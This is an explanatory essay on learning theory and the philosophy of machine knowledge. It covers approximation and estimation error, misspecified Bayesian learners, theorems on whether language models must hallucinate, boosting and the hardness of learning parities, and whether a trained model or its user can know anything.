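A learner cannot find a target that lies outside its hypothesis class, but it can find nearly the best function in the class. Suppose the target is f\*(x) = x², all inputs between 0 and 1 are equally likely, and the class contains only straight lines. By average squared error, the closest line is x − 1/6, with an error of 1/180, or about 0.0056. This is the approximation error, and no amount of data reduces it.

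The estimation error comes from the sample. With two noise-free examples, the learner draws a line through both points, and its average squared error over all such samples is 1/30. The estimation error is therefore 1/30 − 1/180 = 1/36, five times the approximation error. If the learner instead fits a line by least squares to a large number n of examples, the estimation error is about 1/(70n), or 0.00014 with 100 examples. The learner never finds the parabola, but its line soon accounts for about 94 percent of the variation in the target.

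Theorists call this kind of learning agnostic because it assumes nothing about the target. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, defines it for yes-or-no labels. The examples may come from any distribution over pairs of inputs and labels, even one that no function fits perfectly. If OPT is the lowest error of any function in the class, the learner must, with high probability, find a guess with an error of at most OPT + ε. The earlier figure of 351,000 emails for a spam filter came from a guarantee of this type.

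The guarantee is of little use when OPT is large. If the inputs range from −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1, the best line for x² is flat, at a height of 1/3. A learner restricted to lines then does no better than one that always guesses the average value of x². A hold-out test would reveal the large error, but not which other class to try.

Agnostic learning can also take too long. With 20 features, a computer can check every "all of these features" filter, but with 100 features there are about 10³⁰ filters, too many to check. If one of them fits the data perfectly, a computer can find such a filter quickly by starting with every feature required and dropping each feature that some spam message lacks. If none fits perfectly, there may be no shortcut. Servedio reports that even if some conjunction (a filter that requires some features to be present and may require others to be absent) is right on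 99 percent of the examples, no efficient algorithm can always find a linear classifier that is right on 51 percent, unless P = NP. P = NP would mean that computers can efficiently solve every problem whose solutions they can efficiently check. Servedio's result applies to the worst case, in which the exceptions fall in the most confusing places. If noise flips labels at random, an efficient algorithm can learn conjunctions at any noise rate below one half.

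### Bayesian learners whose models are all wrong

A Bayesian learner also works with a limited set of models, and usually none of them is exactly true. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, explains that, under certain regularity conditions, the learner's beliefs still concentrate on the model with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth. However, the learner will generally misjudge how uncertain it should be. Suppose it estimates a length from repeated measurements whose errors have a standard deviation of 2 millimetres, but its model assumes a standard deviation of 1 millimetre. Its estimate converges to the true length, but its 95 percent intervals are half as wide as they should be, so they contain the true length only about 67 percent of the time, however large the sample.

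One repair is to raise each model's probability for the data to a power w, called the learning rate, before updating. A rate below one makes the learner update more slowly. In this example, a rate of 1/4 gives intervals of the right width. Jewson notes that when a model has several unknown quantities, no single rate can in general correct the uncertainty about all of them.

Without the regularity conditions, a Bayesian can miss the best available model altogether. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) showed this with simulated data in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*. For each data point, they tossed a fair coin. On heads, they drew x at random between −1 and 1 and set y to random noise with an average of zero. On tails, they set both to exactly zero. The average of y is zero for every x, so the best prediction is a flat line at zero.

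Their Bayesian learner considered polynomials of degree up to 50 and gave the flat line a substantial prior probability. But in all its models the noise was equally large at every x, which was false of the data. After 100 data points, its predictions followed a wavy curve. In their experiments generally, the posterior probability shifted to increasingly complex models as the sample grew, and the learner predicted badly. The points at zero caused the trouble, even though they lie exactly on the best line. The learner did well when those points were removed, and also when the learning rate was about 0.4.

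Although the same learner moved away from the truth in squared error, it came close by logarithmic penalty. Its forecasts, which average over many curves, had a lower penalty than any single model in the class. The real noise was more spread out at some inputs than at others. An average of curves can vary in this way, but no single model in the class allowed for it.

Grünwald and van Ommen showed this in experiments on data they designed, and they say that whether it happens with real data needs further study. Their result is still a good reason not to assume that Bayesian updating automatically gives the agnostic guarantee.

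### Must language models hallucinate?

A language model hallucinates when it produces a plausible but false answer. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) argue in *Hallucination is Inevitable* that no training can eliminate this. They represent the truth as a function f that gives the one correct answer to every prompt. They say a model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, it answers at least one prompt wrongly.

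Their proof resembles Putnam's. Suppose a program can list the models h₀, h₁, h₂, … (counting each stage of training as a separate model) and the prompts s₀, s₁, s₂, …. Let f(sᵢ) be an answer that none of the models h₀ to hᵢ gives to sᵢ. Each model hᵢ is then wrong on sᵢ and every later prompt. The function f is computable, and there is one such f on which every model that runs in polynomial time is wrong from some prompt onwards. According to Xu and colleagues, these models include all current language models. The proof requires every model to answer every prompt, which Harrington's programs need not do.

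Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept this theorem and prove a second one. Their learner memorises the training answers and returns an empty string for any other prompt. If the prompts are an i.i.d. sample and every training answer is acceptable, the probability of a hallucination shrinks to zero as the sample grows, because the total probability of the prompts missing from the sample also shrinks to zero. This holds for every possible truth, including the one that Xu and colleagues construct.

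Both theorems can be true because an infinite set of prompts can have a tiny total probability. Suppose the first prompt makes up half of all queries, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, and so on. A model that has memorised the first 20 answers may be wrong on all of the infinitely many others, but those make up only about one query in a million. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) repeats the diagonal argument and concludes that hallucination is "pervasive rather than exceptional", which does not follow.

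Memorising is impractical, however, because the sample size in the proof grows exponentially with the length of the prompts. An alphabet of 27 symbols gives about 4 × 10²⁸ strings of 20 symbols. Suzuki and colleagues also prove that no single sample size is enough for every distribution, although a sufficient size can be calculated if there is a known limit on how often long prompts occur. They acknowledge that the data requirements can be enormous, and say they aimed only to refute the practical reading of the diagonal argument.

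They succeed in that. The target function in the diagonal argument is constructed to contradict a list of models, so it gives no reason to expect errors about, say, the capital of France. But their conclusion that practical hallucinations must come from the data or the algorithm is not very reassuring if no feasible data set is large enough. How often a real model hallucinates depends on regularities in real questions and answers, which neither theorem describes.

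The result also depends on how Xu and colleagues define hallucination. They allow only one correct answer to each prompt, so "I don't know" usually counts as a hallucination. If "I don't know" were acceptable for every prompt, a program that always said it would never hallucinate. Their theorem therefore limits a model's ability to answer every question correctly, not its ability to avoid false statements.

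### When a slight advantage is enough

In the late 1980s, Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant asked whether it is easier to do slightly better than guessing than to be accurate. They called a class weakly learnable if there is one efficient algorithm that, for every target in the class and every distribution, probably finds a guess with an error of at most

1/2 − 1/p.

Here p may grow polynomially with the number of features, meaning no faster than some fixed power of that number. An efficient algorithm's running time is limited in the same way. Both limits may also depend on the length of the description the target needs. Schapire (1990), in *The Strength of Weak Learnability*, proved that every weakly learnable class is also strongly learnable, meaning that an efficient algorithm can make the error as small as one likes.

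Running the weak algorithm several times on the same kind of data might not help, since it could return the same guess each time. Schapire's method, boosting, changes the data instead. The algorithm first learns a guess h₁ from ordinary examples. The method then selects examples so that h₁ is right on only half of them, which forces the algorithm to find a guess h₂ that captures something h₁ misses. The algorithm learns a third guess, h₃, from examples on which h₁ and h₂ disagree. The final guess is a majority vote of the three. If each has an error of at most a on its own examples, the vote has an error of at most 3a² − 2a³, the same bound as if their mistakes were independent.

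An error of 40 percent therefore falls to 35.2 percent. Treating the vote as a new algorithm and repeating the process lowers it to 28.4, 19.7, 10.1, 2.8 and then 0.2 percent. Theorists still use boosting to prove that classes are learnable, as in *Learning Functions of Halfspaces* (2026).

The theorem also implies, as Schapire points out, that if no efficient algorithm can learn a class with 99.9 percent accuracy, none can do even slightly better than guessing on it for every distribution. This applies to some classes even when there is enough data. If computing time doesn't matter, a moderate number of examples is enough to learn any function that a circuit of moderate size computes. But Servedio explains that, under standard assumptions in cryptography, some of these functions are unpredictable for every efficient algorithm. Theorists cannot yet prove this without an assumption, because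 if P = NP, an efficient algorithm could learn every function that such circuits compute.

The words "for every distribution" are essential, as monotone spam filters show. In a monotone filter, adding a feature to a message never changes its label from "spam" to "not spam". If there are 20 features, and a filter labels messages with more than ten features spam and those with fewer than ten not spam, it is monotone no matter how it labels the 184,756 messages with exactly ten. If all messages are equally common, these make up 17.6 percent of the total, so a learner that knows the general pattern can be right about the rest. But if every message has exactly ten features, the learner's guesses about messages it has not seen are no better than chance.

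Kearns and Valiant proved that monotone functions are weakly but not strongly learnable when all inputs are equally common. An efficient learner can do slightly better than guessing, but boosting cannot increase this advantage because the weak algorithm may fail on the examples that boosting selects.

### Do neural networks always learn something?

Chatterjee and Sudijono (2025), in *Non-identifiability distinguishes Neural Networks among Parametric Models*, prove a result that sounds like weak learning for every problem. If knowing the input x reduces the average variance of the outcome y, then, under mild conditions, the best neural network of any given design has a lower average squared error than the best constant guess.

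Straight lines lack this property, as the parabola between −1 and 1 shows. A network with two hidden units does much better on that problem. A ReLU, a common kind of unit, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Adding the outputs for x and −x gives |x|, so the network can produce the guess |x| − 1/6, which has an error of 1/180.

Schapire requires one algorithm, with one minimum advantage, that works for every target in the class and every distribution. Chatterjee and Sudijono prove only that for each distribution there is some network with some advantage. That advantage can be arbitrarily small, and the theorem does not give a sample size or a method of finding the network, so boosting cannot turn the result into a guarantee of accuracy.

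### Parity functions

Parity functions show how hard a target can be to learn even when a good approximation exists. A parity function outputs "yes" when a message contains an odd number of the features in some chosen set. Two different parities disagree on a message when it contains an odd number of the features that belong to exactly one of their two sets. Adding or removing one of those features switches the parities between agreeing and disagreeing, so they agree on exactly half of all possible messages. If all possible messages are equally common, every wrong parity has an error of 50 percent, even if its set differs from the right one by a single feature.

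Without noise, a computer can still find the right parity quickly. Suppose there are three features, and let sᵢ be 1 if feature i is in the set and 0 otherwise. Each labelled message then gives an equation in which 1 + 1 counts as 0.

| Features present | Label | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Yes | s₁ + s₂ = 1 |
| 2 and 3 | Yes | s₂ + s₃ = 1 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | No | s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 0 |

Adding the first and last equations leaves s₃ = 1. The second then gives s₂ = 0, and the first gives s₁ = 1. This method is called Gaussian elimination. With 100 features, there is a more than 99.9 percent chance that 110 random examples rule out every parity except the true one. Elimination then finds it in roughly a million steps.

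Gradient descent, by contrast, relies on averages over the examples, and for a large parity these averages contain almost no information. Kearns made this precise with the statistical query model, in which a learner may ask only how probable some property of a labelled example is, and receives an approximate answer. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman, in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*, cite a bound for such learners that does not rest on any unproved assumption. To do even slightly better than guessing on every parity of 100 features, a learner needs either more than five billion queries or answers accurate to within one part in five billion. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) explains that gradient descent fits the statistical query model if its gradients are approximate. According to *Statistical Queries and Statistical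 Algorithms* (2020), most known learning methods have a version that fits it too.

The bound shows only that each algorithm fails on some parity, and it allows the errors in the answers to be as misleading as possible. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, remove both limitations for one standard case. They prove that gradient descent with small random perturbations fails to train ReLU networks with one hidden layer on any particular parity of a large enough set of features. A network with 3,001 hidden units can compute the parity of 3,000 features exactly. They measure success by the average product of the network's output and the true label (1 or −1), which is 1 for a perfect network. Their theorem implies that, with a step size of at most 1 and perturbations with a standard deviation of 0.01, this average is almost certainly still below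 10⁻⁷² after ten billion steps.

They prove a similar result for squared error with a single ReLU. Some setting of its weights beats the constant guess by an amount that shrinks only polynomially as the set grows, but training beats that guess by only an exponentially small amount unless it runs for exponentially many steps. So a network with a modest advantage exists, as Chatterjee and Sudijono's theorem suggests, but gradient descent does not find it.

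This limit applies to particular combinations of network and training method. Shoshani and Shamir note that gradient descent can learn any parity if the network is contrived enough to carry out, in effect, Gaussian elimination. Parities of small sets are also easier to learn. If the target depends on only 3 of 100 features, there are only 161,700 candidates, and *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that gradient descent learns such parities in close to the minimum time that the statistical query model allows.

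### Noisy parities

Noise defeats elimination because the method adds labels together. Blum and colleagues show that if each label is wrong with probability η, the sum of s labels is right with probability

½ + ½(1 − 2η)ˢ.

With 10 percent noise, a single label is right 90 percent of the time, a sum of ten labels 55 percent, and a sum of 50 labels 50.0007 percent. With 100 features, elimination typically adds dozens of labels to determine each feature.

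The noisy data still contain enough information to identify the true parity. It disagrees with about 10 percent of the labels, while every other parity disagrees with about half. With 1,000 random examples, the probability that the true parity fits best is above 99.99 percent. But finding it by trying every candidate would mean checking about 10³⁰ parities.

Blum and colleagues found a faster method that adds fewer labels. They divide the features into blocks and add pairs of examples that match on a whole block, which cancels that block. With 100 features in four blocks of 25, this can isolate a single feature by adding only eight examples. The sum is right 58 percent of the time, so repeating this and taking a majority vote reveals whether the feature is in the set. However, each attempt starts with about 134 million examples. The running time is 2 to a power proportional to n/log n, where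 n is the number of features, only slightly better than exponential. Servedio reports that this is still the best known running time and that researchers commonly believe no polynomial-time algorithm exists, though nobody has proved it.

If they are right, no efficient algorithm can approximate a noisy parity either, even when all messages are equally common. Suppose an efficient algorithm could find a guess that was right on 51 percent of messages. The guess is a program, so we could run it on any message. A method by Eyal Kushilevitz and Yishay Mansour, which Servedio describes, uses such runs to list every parity that agrees with the guess that often. There are at most 2,500 of them, and we could use the 1,000 noisy examples to identify the target. Any efficient algorithm that did slightly better than chance would therefore let us find the target exactly and efficiently.

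The table sets these cases beside two from earlier sections.

| Setting | What fails | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| "All numbers" or "all but one", from members alone | Settling on the exact set | A guess that is wrong about at most one number |
| All computable sequences | Learning to predict every one with a program that always answers | Harrington's programs, each right on all but finitely many inputs |
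| Target outside the hypothesis class, i.i.d. sample | Finding the target | Nearly the best function in the class, given enough computing time |
| Bayesian learner whose models are all wrong | Correct uncertainty, and sometimes finding the best model | Convergence to the closest model, under regularity conditions |
| Truth contrived to contradict a list of language models | Being right on all but finitely many prompts | A probability of error as low as one likes, given enough data |
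| Class that no efficient algorithm can learn accurately | A guaranteed advantage over guessing on every distribution | Possibly an advantage on particular distributions |
| Large parity without noise | Standard gradient descent, which gains almost nothing | The exact answer, by elimination |
| Large parity with noisy labels | Any efficient method, if the common conjecture is true | The exact answer, by an infeasibly long search |

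## Whether a machine that learns this way has knowledge

Many learning rules end with a guess that is close to the target but never equal to it. Others are certain to reach the target eventually but do not indicate when they have. Whether a machine that follows such a rule knows anything about its target depends on what knowledge is. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nearly all philosophers accept that a person knows something only if she believes it and it is true. They also agree that a lucky guess is not knowledge, but they disagree about what makes a true belief more than a lucky guess.

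### An approximate function and an exact claim

According to one argument, knowledge requires truth and a machine cannot reach the true function, so the machine knows nothing about that function. Hardly anyone disputes the first premise. The second is true of some problems and false of others, but we can grant it for the spam filter that mislabelled 200 of 10,000 new emails in a hold-out test.

The conclusion still does not follow, because truth is a property of claims, and many claims about an imperfect filter are true. If the filter's error is 2.1 percent, then "this filter errs on at most 4 percent of such emails" is exactly true. The claim is also well supported, because a filter that erred on more than 4 percent of such emails would have less than a one in a billion billion chance of making 200 or fewer mistakes in the test. The claim is also about the target f\*, because it rules out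 every function that disagrees with the filter on more than 4 percent of such emails.

| Claim | Can it be exactly true if the filter is not f\*? | Possible support |
|---|---|---|
| "This filter is the true function" | No | None |
| "This filter errs on at most 4 percent of such emails" | Yes | A hold-out test |
| "No filter in the class is more than one percentage point better" | Yes | An agnostic learning guarantee |
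| "This email is spam" | Yes | The filter's label and its error rate |

Hanti Lin uses a claim like the third to reply to instrumentalists, who think that science should aim for useful models instead of true theories. Someone who picks the most accurate of several models is still looking for a truth, namely which model is the most accurate.

A low error rate may not be enough for anyone to know that a particular email is spam, even though the error rate can be known. In a fair lottery with a thousand tickets and one prize, each ticket has a 99.9 percent chance of losing, yet many philosophers deny that a ticket's owner knows, before the draw, that it will lose. If they are right, a high probability of being correct is not enough for knowledge.

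The word "such" limits the claim to mail like that in the test. If spammers change their methods, the same claim about next year's mail may be false, and so not something anyone knows. Any limit on the error of an estimate of the natural rate of interest depends on assumptions that no observation can test. The sceptic has a better case there because the claim lacks support, though it may still be true.

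Accurate predictions are also better evidence that a model will keep predicting well than that it captures how the world works. Votsis sets out an argument that an accurate deep-learning model is more than a stopgap because at least some of its outputs match independent measurements. Votsis also considers pruning, in which engineers delete the parts of a network that contribute least to its accuracy. A pruned network can be less than a fifth of its original size and just as accurate. This may be a sign that simpler models are closer to the truth, or pruning may only save time and memory. The network that predicted orbits almost perfectly did not apply Newton's law after fine-tuning, which is a reason not to infer from accuracy alone that a model captures how the world works.

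### The stopped clock

The opposite argument, that a machine's outputs are knowledge if its method converges to the truth, fails. Ordinary induction converges to the truth in the raven problem. But if the first nineteen ravens are black and the twentieth is white, the answer it gave after nineteen, "all ravens are black", was false and therefore not knowledge.

Suppose we count only the true outputs as knowledge. A rule that answers "no" to "Are all ravens black?" after exactly ten black ravens, and otherwise follows ordinary induction, also converges. If the twentieth raven is white, the rule's answer after the tenth is true, but only by luck, since ten black ravens are no evidence for a white one.

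Kim and Kang make a similar point with a broken clock. If its hands have stopped at two, someone who looks at it at 2 p.m. gets the right time without learning what time it is. This clock never converges to the truth, but it would if a repairer fixed it tomorrow and it then stayed right for ever. Someone who reads it once an hour would then be following a method that is wrong only finitely often. They would still not know the time at 2 p.m. today by relying on the clock, even though its reading is correct. So even a true output of a convergent method may not be knowledge.

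A stopped clock that reads two at two o'clock is right by luck, because its hands would have pointed to two whatever the time was. Kim and Kang's theorem about lucky matches concerns something else, a machine whose forecast differs from the true chance infinitely often later on. Later failures do not make an earlier reading lucky. Suppose an accurate clock runs for ten years and then stops for good. It will be wrong infinitely often, so it fails Kim's criterion of being right on all but finitely many occasions, yet anyone who read it during those ten years knew the time.

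The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the philosopher Kevin Kelly also uses the image of a stopped watch, comparing it to a fixed bias towards simple theories. An inquirer with this bias may be right if the world happens to be simple, but would have chosen the same theory even if the world were not.

### Reliability

In the 1970s the philosopher Alvin Goldman developed a theory of knowledge that covers both clocks. Schmidt and Blatt (2026) summarise it in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* as the view that a belief is justified if it results from a process that is likely enough to produce true beliefs in the relevant context. The believer does not have to know that the process is reliable. Whether reading a clock is reliable depends on whether the clock is working at the time, not on whether it will stop in ten years or be repaired tomorrow.

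Reliability is therefore different from convergence. A spam filter that engineers have stopped training no longer converges to anything, but it can still label about 98 percent of emails correctly. A universally consistent rule does converge, but it may be hardly better than guessing at every sample size anyone will ever collect.

We have to measure a rate of true beliefs over some set of cases, and any single belief belongs to many such sets. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing among these sets the generality problem. In machine learning, the choice of population can determine whether a belief counts as justified.

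*Beyond transparency* (Durán 2025) discusses a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. They used about 1,850 identity photographs, about 1,120 of people with no convictions and the rest of people who had been convicted or were wanted for crimes. The network had a 0.954 probability of ranking a random criminal above a random non-criminal, which Durán treats as an accuracy of about 95 percent. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network on random labels, its accuracy fell to 48 percent, which they took as evidence that the original result was not due to overfitting.

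Durán argues that Wu and Zhang are not justified in believing that someone is a criminal on the basis of the person's face, however accurately the network sorts the photographs. In Durán's theory, computational reliabilism, a person is justified in believing an output if a reliable algorithm produced it. Accuracy alone is not enough evidence of reliability, because researchers can inflate it by their choice of data and settings. The evidence also includes sound methods of construction, expert knowledge of the subject and scrutiny by other scientists.

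Goldman's simpler theory already explains much of what is wrong here. Suppose the network correctly classifies 95 percent of criminals and 95 percent of everyone else. Among the people in the photographs, about 93 percent of those it flags are criminals. If the police use it on 10,000 people of whom 100 are criminals, it flags 95 criminals and 495 others, so only 16 percent of those flagged are criminals. The belief that a flagged person is a criminal therefore comes from a process that is reliable for the people in the photographs but unreliable for the people the police check.

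Durán can accept this, since he defines reliability as a tendency to produce true outputs over an appropriate range of cases, not as a track record. But if such a network were right about 95 percent of the people it flagged in the general population, those beliefs would be justified on Goldman's theory. Anyone who still denied that they were justified would need a reason other than how often they are true.

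### Assurance about the method or about the answer

Internalists hold that what justifies a belief must be accessible to the believer. Kim's requirement that a machine be assured of its own success is internalist in this sense. Lin finds a weaker form of internalism in Peirce, whose inquirer has to be able to work out, from assumptions she does not doubt, that her method must eventually reach the truth.

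The raven inquirer can do this before she has seen a single raven. She can also prove that no method could guarantee a true answer after any fixed number of ravens. Kelly thinks a procedure is justified by a negative fact of this kind, that no other method could do better. But she has no assurance that her present answer is true, because the next raven may be white. Peirce, as Lin reads him, requires assurance only about the method, whereas Kim requires it about the answer.

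Knowing that a method will eventually give right answers is not enough to know that its current answer is right. If the owner of the stopped clock knows that it will be repaired by tomorrow, he can prove that all his readings from then on will be right, but he still does not know the time today. This is not an objection to Lin, who proposes convergence as a necessary condition for a justified method, not as a definition of knowledge. Kim's stronger requirement excludes today's reading, but also almost every conclusion anyone has drawn from a sample.

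### True beliefs that last

A third approach concerns what would happen to a belief as more evidence came in. Kelly models knowledge as the culmination of a learning process. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects learning theory with defeasibility theories, which hold that a true belief is knowledge only if learning further truths would not lead the believer to abandon it. The idea goes back to Plato's *Meno*, which describes true opinions as valuable while they stay but liable to run away until something ties them down.

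This excludes the lucky answer at the tenth raven, because the rule drops it at the eleventh. But a rule can also keep a lucky answer. Suppose a rule answers "no" from the start and switches to "yes" only after a million black ravens. If the twentieth raven is white, the rule's first answer is true and the rule never drops it, even though it was a guess. To exclude this case, we must require that the rule never drop a true answer in any possible world. Ordinary induction meets this requirement, but this rule doesn't, because it drops a true "no" if the first white raven comes after the millionth.

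This standard is easy to meet. If all ravens are black, someone who follows ordinary induction meets it after seeing one raven. She would then know that all ravens are black without being able to tell that she knew it. A defender can reply, as reliabilists do, that knowing something does not require knowing that one knows it. But one raven still seems too few. Stability answers part of Carnap's objection, because a convergent rule that never drops a true answer cannot answer "no" after a run of black ravens. But stability does not determine how many ravens are enough, since such a rule may first answer "yes" after one raven or after a million.

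Some questions have no stable method, or no convergent method at all. *Topological Semantics for Common Inductive Knowledge* (Namachivayam, 2026) gives an example in which Alice has promised Bob that she will keep enough collateral in an account. Bob checks the account regularly and wants to know whether, from some point on, it will always hold enough. No method converges to the right answer in every case. Alice could keep enough in the account until the method answers "yes", empty it until the method answers "no", and repeat this forever. The right answer would then be "no", but the method would keep returning to "yes".

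Bob can instead consider the more specific claim that the account will fall short at most twice and then have enough for good. He answers "yes" while the account has enough and "no" while it doesn't, and after a third shortfall he answers "no" permanently. He therefore changes his answer at most five times. If the account falls short only once, the claim is true and Bob's answer settles on "yes". The claim implies that the account will eventually have enough for good, so he can have a lasting true belief about that too. Namachivayam calls this inductive knowledge.

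What Bob can know in this way depends on how many changes of answer he will tolerate. If the account falls short ten times before it recovers for good, he must tolerate 21 changes. Timing also matters. When there is a single shortfall, Bob's "yes" is already true beforehand, but he will later drop it. His "yes" lasts only after the recovery, and even then he cannot tell from what he observes that no further shortfall is coming.

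Even this standard is too strict for a machine that learns from random samples, because no informative method can guarantee that it will never drop a true answer.

### A mathematical definition of knowledge

Daniel Andrés Díaz-Pachón, Ola Hössjer and colleagues define both learning and knowledge mathematically in *Statistical learning does not always entail knowledge*. They assume a set of possible worlds, one of which, x₀, is the true one. Let T be the set of worlds in which some claim is true. An ignorant person assigns probabilities P₀ to the worlds, and an agent who has seen data assigns probabilities P. The difference the data make to the claim is the active information,

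I⁺(T) = log P(T) − log P₀(T).

The agent has learned about the claim if this number is positive and the claim is true, or if the number is negative and the claim is false. Learning is full if the agent assigns probability one to a true claim or probability zero to a false one.

To acquire knowledge, the agent must also have better beliefs about the true world, x₀. It must not have ruled out x₀. For every distance ε, it must give the worlds within ε of x₀ at least as much probability as the ignorant person does, and for some ε it must give them more. The agent has full knowledge of the claim when it gives x₀ a probability of one.

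One of their examples concerns where a person lives. Suppose there are ten cities, six of them northern, and she lives in a northern one. An ignorant person gives each city a probability of 10 percent, and so gives "she lives in the north" 60 percent. The agent learns from polls only that she lives in the north. It then gives that claim a probability of one, which is full learning, and gives each northern city a probability of one sixth. Her actual city now has a probability above 10 percent, so the agent has acquired some knowledge, but not full knowledge. Another agent that is certain she lives in the wrong northern city has also fully learned that she lives in the north, but it has acquired no knowledge of this because it has ruled out her actual city.

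The paper's main theorem about finite sets of worlds determines how many features the data must reveal. If there are d worlds and n yes-or-no features, full knowledge of every claim is possible with well-chosen features when

n ≥ log₂ d.

If n is less than the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible worlds, then for any choice of n features, some world, if it is the true one, cannot be fully known. This is because n features sort the worlds into at most 2ⁿ groups, and the data cannot distinguish worlds in the same group. Telling ten cities apart takes at least four features, because three make only eight groups, and more polls about the same three features would not help.

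This result about identifiability is useful, but the definitions are less convincing as an account of knowledge. Full knowledge of one claim requires knowing everything else about the true world, so nobody could fully know that the woman lives in the north without knowing her city. The conditions also depend only on the agent's final probabilities, not on how it arrived at them. With four features, an agent that misinterprets its data could become certain of the right city by luck, and this would count as full knowledge under the definition. Díaz-Pachón and colleagues added the extra conditions to exclude luck, but those conditions exclude only luck that leaves the agent wrong about the world.

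Díaz-Pachón and colleagues also distinguish learning about the world from secondary learning, which is learning what someone else believes. An agent that sees more and more samples of another agent's beliefs converges to those beliefs, whether or not they are true. They argue that an agent does not truly acquire knowledge about the world this way, and that machine learning algorithms often learn this way because they reproduce human beliefs. This concern is justified when the source is wrong, but people learn most of what they know about history and distant countries from others. If beliefs acquired from others could never be knowledge, most of what we call human knowledge would not qualify either.

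### Does a trained model believe anything?

All these accounts apply directly to a machine only if it has something like beliefs. Kim and Kang treat the probability that a machine computes as its subjective probability, and Díaz-Pachón and colleagues treat an algorithm's probabilities as its beliefs. This convention allows proofs of theorems about machine knowledge, but it also attributes beliefs to very simple programs, such as a single line of code that prints "0.6" as the probability that a coin lands heads.

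In *Learning theory and epistemology*, Kelly (2004) counts any adaptive change in behaviour or belief as learning in a broad sense. Machines, animals and organisations can learn, and so can a genetic population through natural selection. But a population of moths that grows darker over many generations does not believe anything about the colour of trees. So even if machines learn in Kelly's sense, it does not follow that they have beliefs.

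Schmidt and Blatt doubt that it is appropriate to ascribe beliefs in the full sense to current systems, including those based on language models. Their doubt is convincing for a spam filter, which only produces a label, but less so for a system that looks up a fact, uses it in a plan and abandons it when a test fails. People attribute beliefs to one another, and to animals, partly because of behaviour like this. Those who think belief also requires consciousness, or a body that acts in the world, will not find this behaviour sufficient.

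"Assurance" is ambiguous in a similar way. In Kim's formal sense, a machine is assured of a claim if it assigns the claim a probability of one, which a programmer can make it do with a line of code. In the ordinary sense, assurance requires a reason, such as the result of a hold-out test. The spam filter has no access to its own test result, so it cannot be assured in this sense that it errs on at most 4 percent of emails. An agent that can run the test and read the report has at least the evidence it needs for such assurance.

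### When the knower is the user

Whether a machine has beliefs matters less if the knower is the person who relies on it, because the machine's output is then evidence, like a thermometer reading. The researcher who tested the spam filter can know that it errs on at most 4 percent of such emails, and can explain how she knows.

But the reliability that matters then depends on more than the machine. Schmidt and Blatt criticise earlier versions of computational reliabilism for attributing reliability to the computation, when a belief also depends on how the user interprets the output. They describe a rescue robot for hazards such as dirty bombs, whose screen may show "door, 100%". An inexperienced operator may treat this as certain, while someone who knows the system's limitations will be more cautious.

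Suppose such readings are right 99 percent of the time in clear air and 60 percent of the time in smoke, and that a quarter of them come from smoky rooms. A novice who trusts every reading will be right about 89 percent of the time. An expert who trusts only the readings from clear air will be right 99 percent of the time. In clear air both form the same belief from the same reading, but the expert's way of using the robot is more reliable.

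Schmidt and Blatt also argue that how reliable a process must be depends on the moral stakes. A 2 percent error rate may be acceptable for sorting newsletters but not for searching a suspected bomb laboratory. On this view, two people with equally good evidence may differ in whether their beliefs are justified, because one of them has more to lose. Another view is that both have equal knowledge, but the one in the laboratory should check again before acting. The precautions are the same on either view, and the only difference is whether to withhold the word "knowledge".

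According to Goldman, a user of a reliable system can have knowledge without any reason to think the system is reliable. Schmidt and Blatt accept that this kind of justification can separate knowledge from luck, but argue that it cannot guide someone who has to decide which system to trust. A police officer using a robot cannot see from the outside whether her beliefs will be true, so she needs reasons to trust it, and she usually cannot examine code written by hundreds of developers. Schmidt and Blatt therefore recommend that independent bodies certify such systems. Certification makes the internalist's demand for reasons easier to meet, since the officer can have a good reason to trust the robot without understanding how it works. It also makes her knowledge depend on whether the certifiers tested the robot in conditions like hers.

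Some systems act without a user's involvement. If a filter deletes messages it classifies as spam before anyone sees them, the researcher may know that 98 percent of its decisions are right. But unless the filter itself has beliefs, nobody knows that any particular deleted message was spam.
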